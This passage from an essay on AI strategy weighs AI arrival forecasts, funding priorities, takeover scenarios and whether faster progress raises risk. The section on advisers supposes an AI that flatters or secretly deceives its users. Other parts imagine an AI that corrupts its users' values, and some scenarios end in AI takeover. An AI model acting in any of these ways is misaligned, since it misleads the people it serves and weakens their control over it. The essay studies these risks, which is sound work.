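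Better coordination could also make conflicts worse. One reader imagined a few factions that are peaceful and well organised internally but hostile to one another, each an echo chamber that is wrong about something crucial. This is a serious risk if most tools help like-minded people organise. Tools that connect opposing groups, such as neutral mediators or corrections that people on both sides find helpful, are less likely to worsen conflict. Well-organised factions may also find it easier to make deals, since their leaders can make promises and keep them.

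Douglas accepts that the plan needs time and would fail if takeoff, AI's progress from roughly human-level to far beyond it, is very fast. But he thinks people could already get much more out of existing models. Tools that everyone needs, such as a personal adviser, might require nothing better than Claude 4, while tools that need more advanced AI, such as those for international negotiation or overseeing AI companies, would need only a few users. Newer models have since made the claim about tools for everyone easier to believe, but ministries and diplomats may not have become any quicker to adopt new tools.

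Finally, institutions have something like an alignment problem. Douglas says that people are "less than perfect" at making institutions accept correction, overseeing them, and stopping groups inside them from pursuing their own goals. A reader took this to mean that institutions are harder to align than AI, and objected to the comparison. Overseeing the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may be harder than overseeing Claude 4, but the fair comparison is with a future AI that has the Federal Reserve's abilities and powers. The bank has a mandate to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and mostly does so within the law. If an AI with equal powers behaved that well, people would consider alignment solved.

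The same reader gave reasons why institutions might still be harder. Nobody can copy one to test it, read its members' thoughts, or adjust it gradually, as developers do with a neural network during training. Powerful institutions also exist already and may resist change. Douglas answered that he hadn't meant to compare the two, and neither claimed to know which problem is harder. Douglas added that replacing the bank with an aligned AI wouldn't remove the difficulty, because somebody would still have to decide whom or what the AI should serve.

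Despite the misunderstanding, the reader's comparison still usefully suggests that improving institutions people can already partly control may be safer than giving their powers to AI. The Federal Reserve, for example, answers to Congress and employs people who live under its decisions. An institution run mostly by AI might lose some of those restraints. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that institutional reforms alone won't last once powerful people no longer need anyone else's labour. It recommends technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful for as long as possible.

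### Why good advice depends on alignment

One reader thought flattery is probably the biggest obstacle to using AI as a personal adviser, followed by the tendency to invent facts. Suppose half of a minister's plans are good. An honest adviser endorses 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so a plan it endorses has an 82% chance of being good. A flattering adviser endorses 95% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones, so the chance is only 51%. If the minister mistakes the flattering adviser for the honest one, she will be 82% confident in plans that have a 51% chance of being good, and she might be less careful than she would have been without any advice.

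Deliberate deception would be worse, because a misaligned adviser could choose when to mislead her. A mediator might secretly favour the company that built it, and rivals would find it hard to rule this out. If most governments used versions of the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once.

Douglas's plan therefore postpones only part of the alignment problem. People could delay aligning a superintelligence, but they would still need trustworthy AI tools to help them decide to do so. These tools would have to meet a lower standard than a superintelligence would, and some are easy to check. Anyone can compare a year of forecasts with what happened, or follow a fact-checker's references. Advice about what a good future would look like, or which risks are morally acceptable, is much harder to check.

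### Does AI have to be good at philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long argued that this kind of advice matters a great deal. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he says a good long-term future appears to require "getting a lot of philosophical questions right that are hard for us to answer". He lists five ways this might happen:

- People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
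- They solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- AI learns to reason about philosophy from people or from simulations of them.
- Humanity stops technological progress before settling space and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
- AI accepts correction from its users, enough of whom care about philosophy to get the answers right eventually.

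Only the second and third of these clearly require AI to be good at philosophy. Dai mainly argues that every route is difficult, so AI developers have less room for error than they may realise.

A reader asked whether people need to answer such questions to have a pretty good future. Dai admitted there was a significant chance that they don't, but thought it unwise to rely on that. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah was most hopeful about the fifth route. Dai replied that AI might corrupt its users' values, even unintentionally, through the arguments it gives them or the questions it asks. Shah then suggested that an AI that accepts correction could help its users solve metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so an AI that is bad at philosophy wouldn't be much help with it, and meanwhile the AI would speed up technology.

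In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai explains why AI might be worse at philosophy than at other things. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, partly because their training data included too few good pictures of hands. Philosophy also has little good training data, but people can't easily produce more or tell whether an answer is right. Dai later noted that AI had become much better at drawing hands. That doesn't refute his argument, because people have no test for a bad theory of ethics that is as simple as counting fingers.

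A sceptical reader expected AI to learn philosophy from existing books and human feedback, and thought people would notice if it failed. Dai worries that AI might improve just enough to fool them. In a discussion of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* on another forum, he said almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy at the time, but many more people might if it seemed to get better at it but really hadn't.

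In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. In one of his proposals, philosophers would grade AI on the quality of its reasoning, and each generation of AI would then grade the next. This relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Another proposal, from Carl Shulman, is to build several AI systems that reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one about ethics.

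Shulman's proposal would remove systems that reason badly in general. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a system could be excellent at physics and forecasting and still begin its moral reasoning from the wrong intuitions. His more modest claim, that AI will probably get closer to the right answers than people do, is easier to accept. Even then, an adviser that is usually wiser than the minister could be dangerous if she can't tell when it is wrong.

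*Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades. The funder could have a forecasting tool in use by 2028, but by Dai's estimate the philosophical work might not be finished even if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2050. She could start by paying philosophers to write difficult test questions and grade the answers, because developers have little commercial reason to do this and any later attempt to train AI in philosophy would need the graded questions.

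## Which arrival date to plan for

The most likely arrival date isn't necessarily the best one to plan for, because the hypothetical funder has to weigh each date by her leverage as well as by its probability. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if that date turns out to be right. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, an extra alignment researcher could make a large difference, because few others will have had time to help. If it arrives in 2060, thousands of people may have spent whole careers on the problem, and one more will make little difference.

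### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled this trade-off in two ways. He split AI safety into two problems. The AI-soon problem, S, is the one people face if they first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years (by 2035). The AI-later problem, L, is the one they face if that happens in 20 to 70 years (2035 to 2085). He left out later dates because current work would probably matter less for them, and he acknowledged that the 20-year cut-off was somewhat arbitrary.

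The value v(X) of one extra unit of work on a problem X is the probability p(X) that people will face the problem, times the chance m(X) that the extra unit solves it. So the two kinds of work compare like this:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × m(S)/m(L)

Estimating m is difficult. Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose a solution could take anywhere from 10 to 10 million researcher-years, and each of the six tenfold ranges in between is equally likely to contain the amount needed. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then adds one sixth to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes ten times as much extra work. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to that total.

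Call the total r(X). It covers everything that anyone will do on the problem before the solution is needed, adjusted for relevance. Work done today may also turn out to be less relevant than work done just before the AI arrives, which is the nearsightedness that Ord described in 2014. Cotton-Barratt writes n(X) for the relevance of today's work, and gets

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

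The last ratio is upside down compared with the others because extra work is worth less where there is already more of it. He dropped a term for how widely the difficulty of each problem might vary. If difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, that term would change the answer only by a factor of two.

Cotton-Barratt then asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked, to estimate the ratios. Eight estimated the first ratio after a discussion, and five estimated each of the others without discussion.

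| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early and late arrival | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but an extra unit of work on it was worth over three times as much, mainly because other people would have time to do ten times as much work before a late arrival.

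This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work people do later, which Cotton-Barratt doubted. So he built a second model with the opposite assumption, that work on each problem attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. Let h(X) be the work done so far. After t years of growth at rate g, the total is h(X) × e^(gt). One extra unit today raises h(X) by a fraction 1/h(X), and it raises every later total by the same fraction. Since success depends on the logarithm of the total, that fraction adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes. The date drops out, and

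v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

The two models differ on how much a year of work aimed at late arrival contributes. In the direct-work model, later researchers do so much more that the year's work becomes a tiny part of the total. In the growth model, the year's work attracts a few more people, who attract others, so its contribution grows as fast as everyone else's. The growth model probably overstates the value of work aimed at late arrival, since fields also grow for outside reasons and don't grow exponentially for seventy years. Cotton-Barratt chose models that err in opposite directions and expected the true value to lie between them.

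He concluded that work on late arrival is useful mainly when it attracts more people and attention, and that early arrival probably deserved more effort than it was getting. He held the second conclusion weakly, because replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse it. The product of the estimates in the direct-work model ranges from 0.12 using the lowest to 153 using the highest. He also warned that both models depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption. If researchers had good reason to think that alignment needed about 5,000 researcher-years, a project that could only reach 500 would be nearly worthless, however neglected it was.

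The models are still useful for estimating how probable early arrival has to be before it deserves priority. With the other medians fixed, work on early arrival is better in the direct-work model if p(S)/p(L) is above 1/15, which means a probability of early arrival above about 6%. In the growth model, the ratio has to be above 1/3, which means a probability above 25%. The two models give opposite results for estimates between 6% and 25%, so someone in that range has to decide how much of the benefit of today's work will come from the people it attracts.

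Ord's current estimate falls in that gap. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the odds of early against late arrival are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. That is close to the 2015 figure of 0.22, though "soon" meant within 20 years then rather than five. The other estimates have probably changed too. The shorter deadline favours work on early arrival, because other people have less time to help and the systems of 2030 are likely to resemble today's. But far more people work on AI safety than in 2015, so the early problem is less neglected.

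Cotton-Barratt also worried that people avoid preparing for early arrival because they hate looking silly. If someone rightly gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, it will usually seem afterwards that it was never going to. It is hard to ask a person to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste. Ord thinks governments still pay too little attention to early arrival, but he suspects that people who work on AI risk for a living have gone from hedging against it to betting on it.

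### What a long lead time costs

Ord argues that because smart, well-informed forecasters disagree about the date, we should use a broad probability distribution. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that most of those forecasters see things less clearly than they do. The individual forecasts are broad too. Ord's median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 1 in 10 chance on either side. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later.

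The funder has no good way of telling which expert is right, so the argument from expert disagreement works well for her. A forecaster with strong evidence, however, shouldn't set that evidence aside just because others are unconvinced. Disagreement also doesn't justify any particular width for the range of arrival dates.

Slow projects look better when you plan for a broad distribution of arrival dates than when you plan for a single date. After publishing *The Precipice*, Ord thought there wasn't time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes within those five years, the book still has 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline.

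This is the same sum that the funder used for her reform. If V is what a project is worth when it finishes in time, its lead time is L years, and T is the number of years until transformative AI, then

expected value = V × P(T > L)

A slow project is better if it would do more than 1/P(T > L) times as much good as a quick one. The table gives this break-even ratio for each forecast. Ord reports only a few points on each distribution, so most of the figures are interpolations.

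| Lead time | Value kept, Ord | Break-even ratio | Value kept, Kokotajlo | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 1.25 | about 45% | 2.2 |
| 10 years | about 57% | 1.8 | about 24% | 4.2 |
| 25 years | about 36% | 2.8 | about 10% | 10 |

A 25-year programme to raise human intelligence therefore keeps about a third of its value on Ord's forecast and a tenth on Kokotajlo's. To compete with something that works immediately, it has to be about three times as good before this discount on Ord's forecast, or ten times as good on Kokotajlo's. Those are high ratios, but charitable projects often differ by more than that.

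The choice is closer for the ten-year reform of government. In the earlier example, the reform would do one and a half times as much good as alignment research if it finished in time. On Ord's forecast it is worth about 0.86 times as much as the research, and on Kokotajlo's about 0.36 times. A funder who can't choose between the two forecasters should average their probabilities, which makes the reform worth about 0.6 times as much. If she averaged their medians instead, she would plan for 2034 and wrongly conclude that the reform, which finishes in 2037, was worth nothing.

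Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for the arrival of AI, because people's best options are often several times better than their second-best. He gives two examples of projects that succeeded. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Most attempts to start a movement or a field don't grow like this, so the funder needs to include the chance of failure in V before she applies any discount for time.

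Long projects also have to remain useful as the world changes. Ord notes that nine years ago there were no large language models. By 2035, he says, different companies could be in the lead, China could have overtaken the West in making chips, and unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. A reform designed around today's ministries and AI companies could finish on time but target the wrong people. He therefore recommends long projects that don't depend on the details of the present.

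### When a late result still counts

The discount treats a project as worthless if transformative AI comes first. That is about right for a plan to produce brilliant alignment researchers, because by the time they grow up someone will have either solved alignment or failed. But it undervalues better government. If people are still in charge after transformative AI arrives, they will have to decide how to use it and who benefits, and these may be some of their most important decisions.

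If a project that finishes after advanced AI arrives keeps a quarter of its value, its expected value becomes V × [P(T > L) + 0.25 × P(T ≤ L)]. On Kokotajlo's forecast, this raises the expected value of a 25-year project from 10% of V to about 33%, and lowers its break-even ratio from 10 to 3. On Ord's forecast, the expected value rises from 36% to 52%. So the value of a slow project can depend as much on how useful it would be after advanced AI arrives as on which forecast is right.

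*Timelines to what?*, a post on the Substack of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, proposes replacing the deadline with a distribution of when the most important decisions will happen. The post uses the example of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives AI research a 50% chance of being fully automated by about March 2031. Even so, he endorsed a distribution that puts only 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036, and 40% after 2036.

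The post then adjusts for leverage. It counts decisions before 2029 three times as heavily as those in 2029–2036, because fewer people are working on them and it is easier to see which companies, techniques and politicians matter. It counts decisions after 2036 a third as heavily as those in 2029–2036. After rescaling to 100%, the weights are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The adjustment reduces the share of importance that falls after 2032 from more than half to less than a third.

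The effect on a real decision can be large. Suppose a master's degree in public policy, taken in 2027 and 2028, would make someone 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. If she skips it, she can work on 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance by the end of 2036. If she takes it, she misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63 from the rest, so the degree is slightly better. But with the leverage weights, skipping the degree is worth 87 and taking it is worth 60.

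A little leverage reverses the result, because the degree in this example stops being worthwhile once decisions before 2029 count more than 1.2 times as much as those in the next eight years. The multiplier of three came from crudely reusing answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the post says the multipliers could be totally wrong. That estimate is too uncertain to justify turning down a degree, but the example shows that leverage can matter more than the forecast.

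### What averting a takeover is worth

Neglect and urgency both seem to favour planning for early arrival. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill raise the further question of how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover, and whether that depends on when advanced AI arrives.

They compare three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Transformative AI might come later, so these dates aren't directly comparable with Ord's. They apply MacAskill and Assadi's division to AI takeover, separating takeover impact (making a takeover less likely) from trajectory impact (improving the future if there is no takeover).

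Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future without one would be good, so they estimated how good that future would be in each scenario. They assumed that what matters is the chance of a nearly ideal future, and broke that chance into four probabilities, each conditional on the ones above it. "Extreme concentration of power" means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.

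| Probability, for 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can make deals with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
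| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rate 2035 highest. Taylor values a future without a takeover 29% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill values it 54% more. Compared with 2045, the figures are 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, so her 93% should be about 75%, which doesn't change the order.

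In these estimates, an early date is bad mainly because a very fast takeoff could help a small group seize power, and a late date is bad partly because China is more likely to lead. Taylor's estimate of the risk from concentrated power depends partly on whether a country gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that it could dominate everyone else. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of getting one and a 22% risk of a coup if it does, which contributes about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance and a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it gets the advantage, which contributes 5 points. In the 2045 scenario, the American contribution falls to about 2 points and the Chinese one rises to 25.

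The 50% figure for China is a guess, which MacAskill shares, and he puts the risk in the United States at only 10% to 20%. Readers may reasonably dispute a gap that large, because it depends on today's difference between the two political systems lasting for twenty years. Ord doubts that anyone knows what state the United States will be in even by 2035. MacAskill also mentions Taylor's counterargument that if AI floods the world with persuasive but harmful ideologies, a state that controls information might resist them better than an open society.

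Taylor and MacAskill think the future looks worse if advanced AI arrives late, mainly because of the growing influence of authoritarian governments. This reason fits MacAskill's figures better than Taylor's. Most of the drop in his total between 2035 and 2045 comes from the row about good values, which he thinks depends heavily on which country leads. Most of the drop in hers comes from the row about reflection, where she worries that AI will change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. If she cut the risk of concentrated power under Chinese dominance from 50% to 10%, the 2045 scenario would look slightly safer than 2035 on the first row, but its total would still be far lower.

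Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in the numbers. They describe most of them as illegible guesses, and say they might have rated 2027 highest on another day or with a slightly different model. They had expected late dates to come out best, because early ones seem chaotic, but doing the exercise made them unsure. The exercise is still useful because it shows that the argument from neglect is incomplete. Saving a future is worth less if that future would be bad, and no one has a good estimate of how AI's arrival date affects how good the future would be.

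### Different people should plan for different dates

Someone working to prevent an AI takeover should plan for the 2027 scenario rather than the 2035 one if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more in the earlier one, by Taylor's estimates, or at least 54% more, by MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill think researchers and policymakers who already know the field could plausibly do this, because they can start today and there wouldn't be time to train many others before 2027.

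Their estimates of leverage don't include the probability of each date, so she still has to multiply by it. Suppose she could cut the risk by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by one in the 2035 scenario. Her leverage would then be about 1.6 times as high in the earlier scenario using Taylor's figures, and 1.3 times as high using MacAskill's. If she thinks the later scenario is twice as likely, she should plan for the later one.

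Money is different, because it is hard to spend quickly. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on preventing takeover before 2027. By 2035 there would be more organisations and trained researchers to fund. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and if that continued for the eight years between the two scenarios, its resources would grow two- to sixfold. Funders might also be able to pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour, which they could expand much faster than a human workforce. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders who want to prevent a takeover should plan for dates closer to 2035.

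The agents Chen and colleagues tested are an early version of this labour, but a funder who wants AI to do the harder alignment research would still have to wait.

People who work on institutions mostly have a trajectory impact, so their work helps only if there is no AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is less likely if advanced AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on preventing it and scientists will know more. Takeoff will probably also be slower, which would give developers time to use weaker AI systems they trust to monitor stronger ones. The best argument against this is that today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn so much about human values from human writing, which a later kind of AI might not do.

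It is less clear whether a given effort would improve the future more if advanced AI arrives late. Reformers would by then understand the problems better and have more resources. But people concerned about AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies, and they would lose much of that influence if governments took control of AI development or if it moved to China. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively advise people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover to plan for an arrival date around 2045.

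This advantage is modest. If, for example, the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 one, the same improvement would be worth only a third more in the later scenario. The lead time matters far more for the funder's reform. A reform that finishes in 2037 does almost nothing in the 2027 scenario and comes slightly late in the 2035 one, so she has to judge it mainly by what it would achieve if AI research is automated well after that. The 25-year programme finishes after all three dates.

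If AI comes early, only people working now can help, and if it comes late, there will be time to change plans. This is a good reason to put off work on late arrival that would take no more time or money in 2035 than it does today, but not work that has to happen in sequence or that compounds, because starting that work ten years later means finishing it ten years later. Examples include founding a field, raising a generation of more able people, and building an AI safety community in China, which Taylor and MacAskill expect to take a long time.

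So people who agree about the probabilities can still be right to plan for different dates. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that staff at leading AI developers and people in key government jobs should concentrate on very early arrival, and people still at school on later arrival. Ord makes a similar point about the whole portfolio of work. He compares a government whose experts say "we don't know" to a mayor who is told that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't just pick the forecast he likes best and carry on as normal.

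A single funder's best choice depends on what others are already doing. Ord thinks the people most concerned about AI probably do too little work that needs five or more years to produce results. *Timelines to what?* is less critical of the AI safety field, and suggests that its present balance of effort may not be far from what the paper's leverage weights imply. Neither source includes a count of how much effort goes to each date. Delaney thinks such a count could be interesting, and it would probably help the funder more than another forecast.

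## Whether a more capable civilisation becomes safer or only faster

Several of the hypothetical funder's options could change when transformative AI arrives. Cleverer people, better universities and better tools for reasoning are useful to anyone, including people building dangerous AI. If a general rise in ability helps those people as much as everyone else, it may only bring the danger forward.

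### A simple race

Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs another 30 years of research and AI capable of taking over needs another 20. Suppose also that a treaty to control such AI would take 12 calendar years to negotiate and put into force, however skilled the diplomats are.

| What changes | Alignment solved after | Dangerous AI after | Is the treaty in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 years | 20 years | Yes |
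| Both kinds of research go twice as fast | 15 years | 10 years | No |
| Alignment goes twice as fast, capability 20% faster | 15 years | 16.7 years | Yes |

Doubling both speeds cuts the gap from ten years to five, but alignment still finishes after capability, and the treaty now comes too late as well. In the last row, alignment finishes first by less than two years, because its speed increased much more than capability's did.

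More generally, let A and C be the years of work that alignment and dangerous capability still need at today's pace, and let a and c be the factors by which their speeds rise. Alignment finishes first if

A/a < C/c, which is the same as a/c > A/C

Here A/C is 1.5, so the factor by which alignment speeds up must be more than 1.5 times the factor for capability. A protective measure that takes a fixed D calendar years is ready in time only if D < C/c.

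Nobody knows A or C, so the funder can't tell whether a project would be enough for alignment to win. But a project that raises a/c improves alignment's odds whatever A and C turn out to be. Speeding up everything equally leaves those odds unchanged, and it leaves less time for anything that takes a fixed number of years, such as passing a law or watching how the first genetically engineered children develop.

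Help that comes late has to favour alignment more heavily. If the speed-up begins after s years, the condition becomes

a/c > (A − s)/(C − s)

After ten years, alignment has 20 years of work left and capability has 10, so a/c has to be above 2 for alignment to finish first. After 15 years, it has to be above 3. This rising threshold is a serious problem for any programme whose first beneficiaries would still be at school.

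In practice, some alignment work may have to wait until there are more advanced systems to study. If so, faster capability research would bring that work forward too.

### Slower growth and differential progress

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that he considered economic growth a huge benefit if he left AI aside. But he expected the future to depend on a race between "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI, and suspected that growth would help the unfriendly kind more. He thought many teams working at once could build an unfriendly AI from separate pieces with plenty of computing power, while a friendly one seemed to need a long series of insights, each building on the one before.

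A richer world can pay for more researchers, but they only speed up work that can be divided among them. Suppose alignment would take 30 years, including 20 years of steps that have to happen in order, and capability would take 20 years, including only 5 years of such steps. Doubling the number of researchers in both fields halves the time the other work takes, so alignment takes 25 years and capability takes 12.5. Alignment now takes twice as long as capability, up from one and a half times as long, even though both fields grew equally.

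Yudkowsky asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He wasn't proposing that anyone try to slow it down, which he thought would have very little effect and might be risky. He also saw that a richer world might develop human intelligence amplification sooner, but he expected the same scientific progress to bring unfriendly AI sooner too.

Some readers doubted that alignment research is so hard to divide among researchers, since peer review and similar institutions already let many mathematicians work on one problem. Others expected stagnation to make society more bitter and less willing to listen to cautious dissenters. The first objection looks stronger now than it did in 2013, because the agents that Chen and colleagues tested did useful alignment work in parallel. But the agents could do this only for failures that people could already measure,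 and Yudkowsky worried about the steps that come before a failure can be measured.

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) describes the usual case for progress, which he kept hearing from academics, philanthropists and engineers. The usual case is that technological, economic and social progress have brought large gains in the past, so more progress should bring more gains, all else being equal. *The basic argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that growth brings both man-made existential dangers and their solutions closer, so it usually doesn't seem to change the chance that the dangers kill us. This view corresponds to equal values of a and c. It is right about the race between the two kinds of research, but too optimistic about treaties and anything else that growth can't speed up.

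One response is to choose which kinds of progress to speed up. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon called this differential intellectual progress, which means advancing risk-reducing ideas ahead of risk-increasing ones. Tomasik's candidates included philosophical sophistication and institutions for cooperation. *If tech progress might be bad, what should we tell people about* lists similar ones, such as the ability to foresee future conflicts and progress that mostly empowers people with good values. These suggestions are sensible, but nobody has measured how much any of them raises a/c.

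The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, prefers "coceleration", accelerating both safety and capability. He defines safety broadly, including protections that companies won't supply or may even oppose. In the simple race, accelerating both is enough only if safety accelerates considerably more. Nielsen also warns that intelligence augmentation could create new opportunities for misuse, even if it helped people deal with an AI that had escaped control.

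In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was more hopeful about cognitive enhancement. Much like Benson-Tilsen, he reasoned that controlling a superintelligence takes foresight, and he suggested that enhancement could therefore help on balance even if it made superintelligence arrive sooner. Whether he is right depends on which kinds of research more intelligent people would speed up most.

### How faster growth could lower total risk

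The best argument for general progress counts the dangers people face while they wait. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), two economists start from a hazard rate, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe per year. They first assume that it depends only on how advanced technology is. If δ(L) is the hazard rate at technology level L, and v is the speed at which technology advances through that level, the total risk is

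X = ∫ δ(L)/v(L) dL

and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). Someone running across a minefield would be safer walking, but someone running through a shower of falling rocks is exposed for less time. This model treats technology like the rocks. If civilisation spends ten years at levels where the hazard is 0.1% a year, those levels add about 1 percentage point of risk. If it passes through them twice as fast, they add half a point.

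Moving faster gets humanity to safety with less total risk if the hazard rate eventually falls close enough to zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed. Standing still is the worst choice, because even a small constant hazard will kill everyone in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924, which might lower the yearly danger but would force people to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

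The second half of the model explains why the hazard might fall. A planner decides how much consumption society should give up for safety. As people get richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Long-run survival is possible only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough (γ > 1 in the model).

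In one illustration, the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This small gain depends on several assumptions.

The first is that everything that protects us speeds up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample, an extreme form of the treaty problem, in which safety improves only with calendar time. The hazard rate is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2), where the first factor is the level of technology after t years and the second is the effect of the protection built up by then. If k is 0.5, the hazard rate summed over all time is 2, which gives humanity a 13.5% chance of surviving. If technology grows faster, with k at 1.5, the sum is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero.

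The model also assumes that the danger comes from having a technology, but some of it may come from developing one. Bostrom calls the first kind state risk and the second step risk, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the second transition risk. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk of disaster, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But crowding them together could make each one more dangerous, for instance because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. If the yearly risk is proportional to the square of the number of experiments that year, a hundred experiments spread evenly over 20 years produce 20 × 5² = 500 units of risk, while the same hundred over 10 years produce 10 × 10² = 1,000.

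2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), which accepts that faster growth increases transition risk in such a case. The later version's abstract still concludes that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high.

A third assumption is that somebody chooses policy sensibly for the whole world. Carl Shulman, commenting on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), objected that countries spend money on dangerous things mainly because they are rivals, not because consumption is low. The philosopher David Thorstad, according to *Summary*, thinks technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, so a society's willingness to give up consumption gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. Both objections apply well to AI, where companies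 that can easily afford safety work are racing each other.

The time scale also matters. A reader of *Existential risk and economic growth* noticed that the graphs in the early version spanned hundreds of years, and that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred, which is the period people worried about AI care about. Another reader, discussing *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspected that the argument fails if the peak risk from AI is high enough, and preferred spending a larger share of resources on safety.

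The model is still useful for estimating the effect of a general acceleration. If existing dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, reaching superintelligence ten years sooner avoids about 1 percentage point of that risk. If losing a decade of preparation raises the risk of an AI takeover by more than that, the acceleration does more harm than good. Someone who thinks takeover is a serious possibility will probably find a 1-point reduction too small to justify losing that time, though someone who is mostly worried about nuclear war could reasonably disagree.

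### What more intelligent people would speed up

Benson-Tilsen favours human intelligence amplification, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he tries to argue himself out of it by listing every reason he can find that it might increase the risk from AGI. He says he doesn't believe many of them as presented, but that some make him hesitate.

He applies essentially the same test as in the race, asking which processes an intervention speeds up most. He assumes anyone could use the technology, because restricting it to people with good intentions would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

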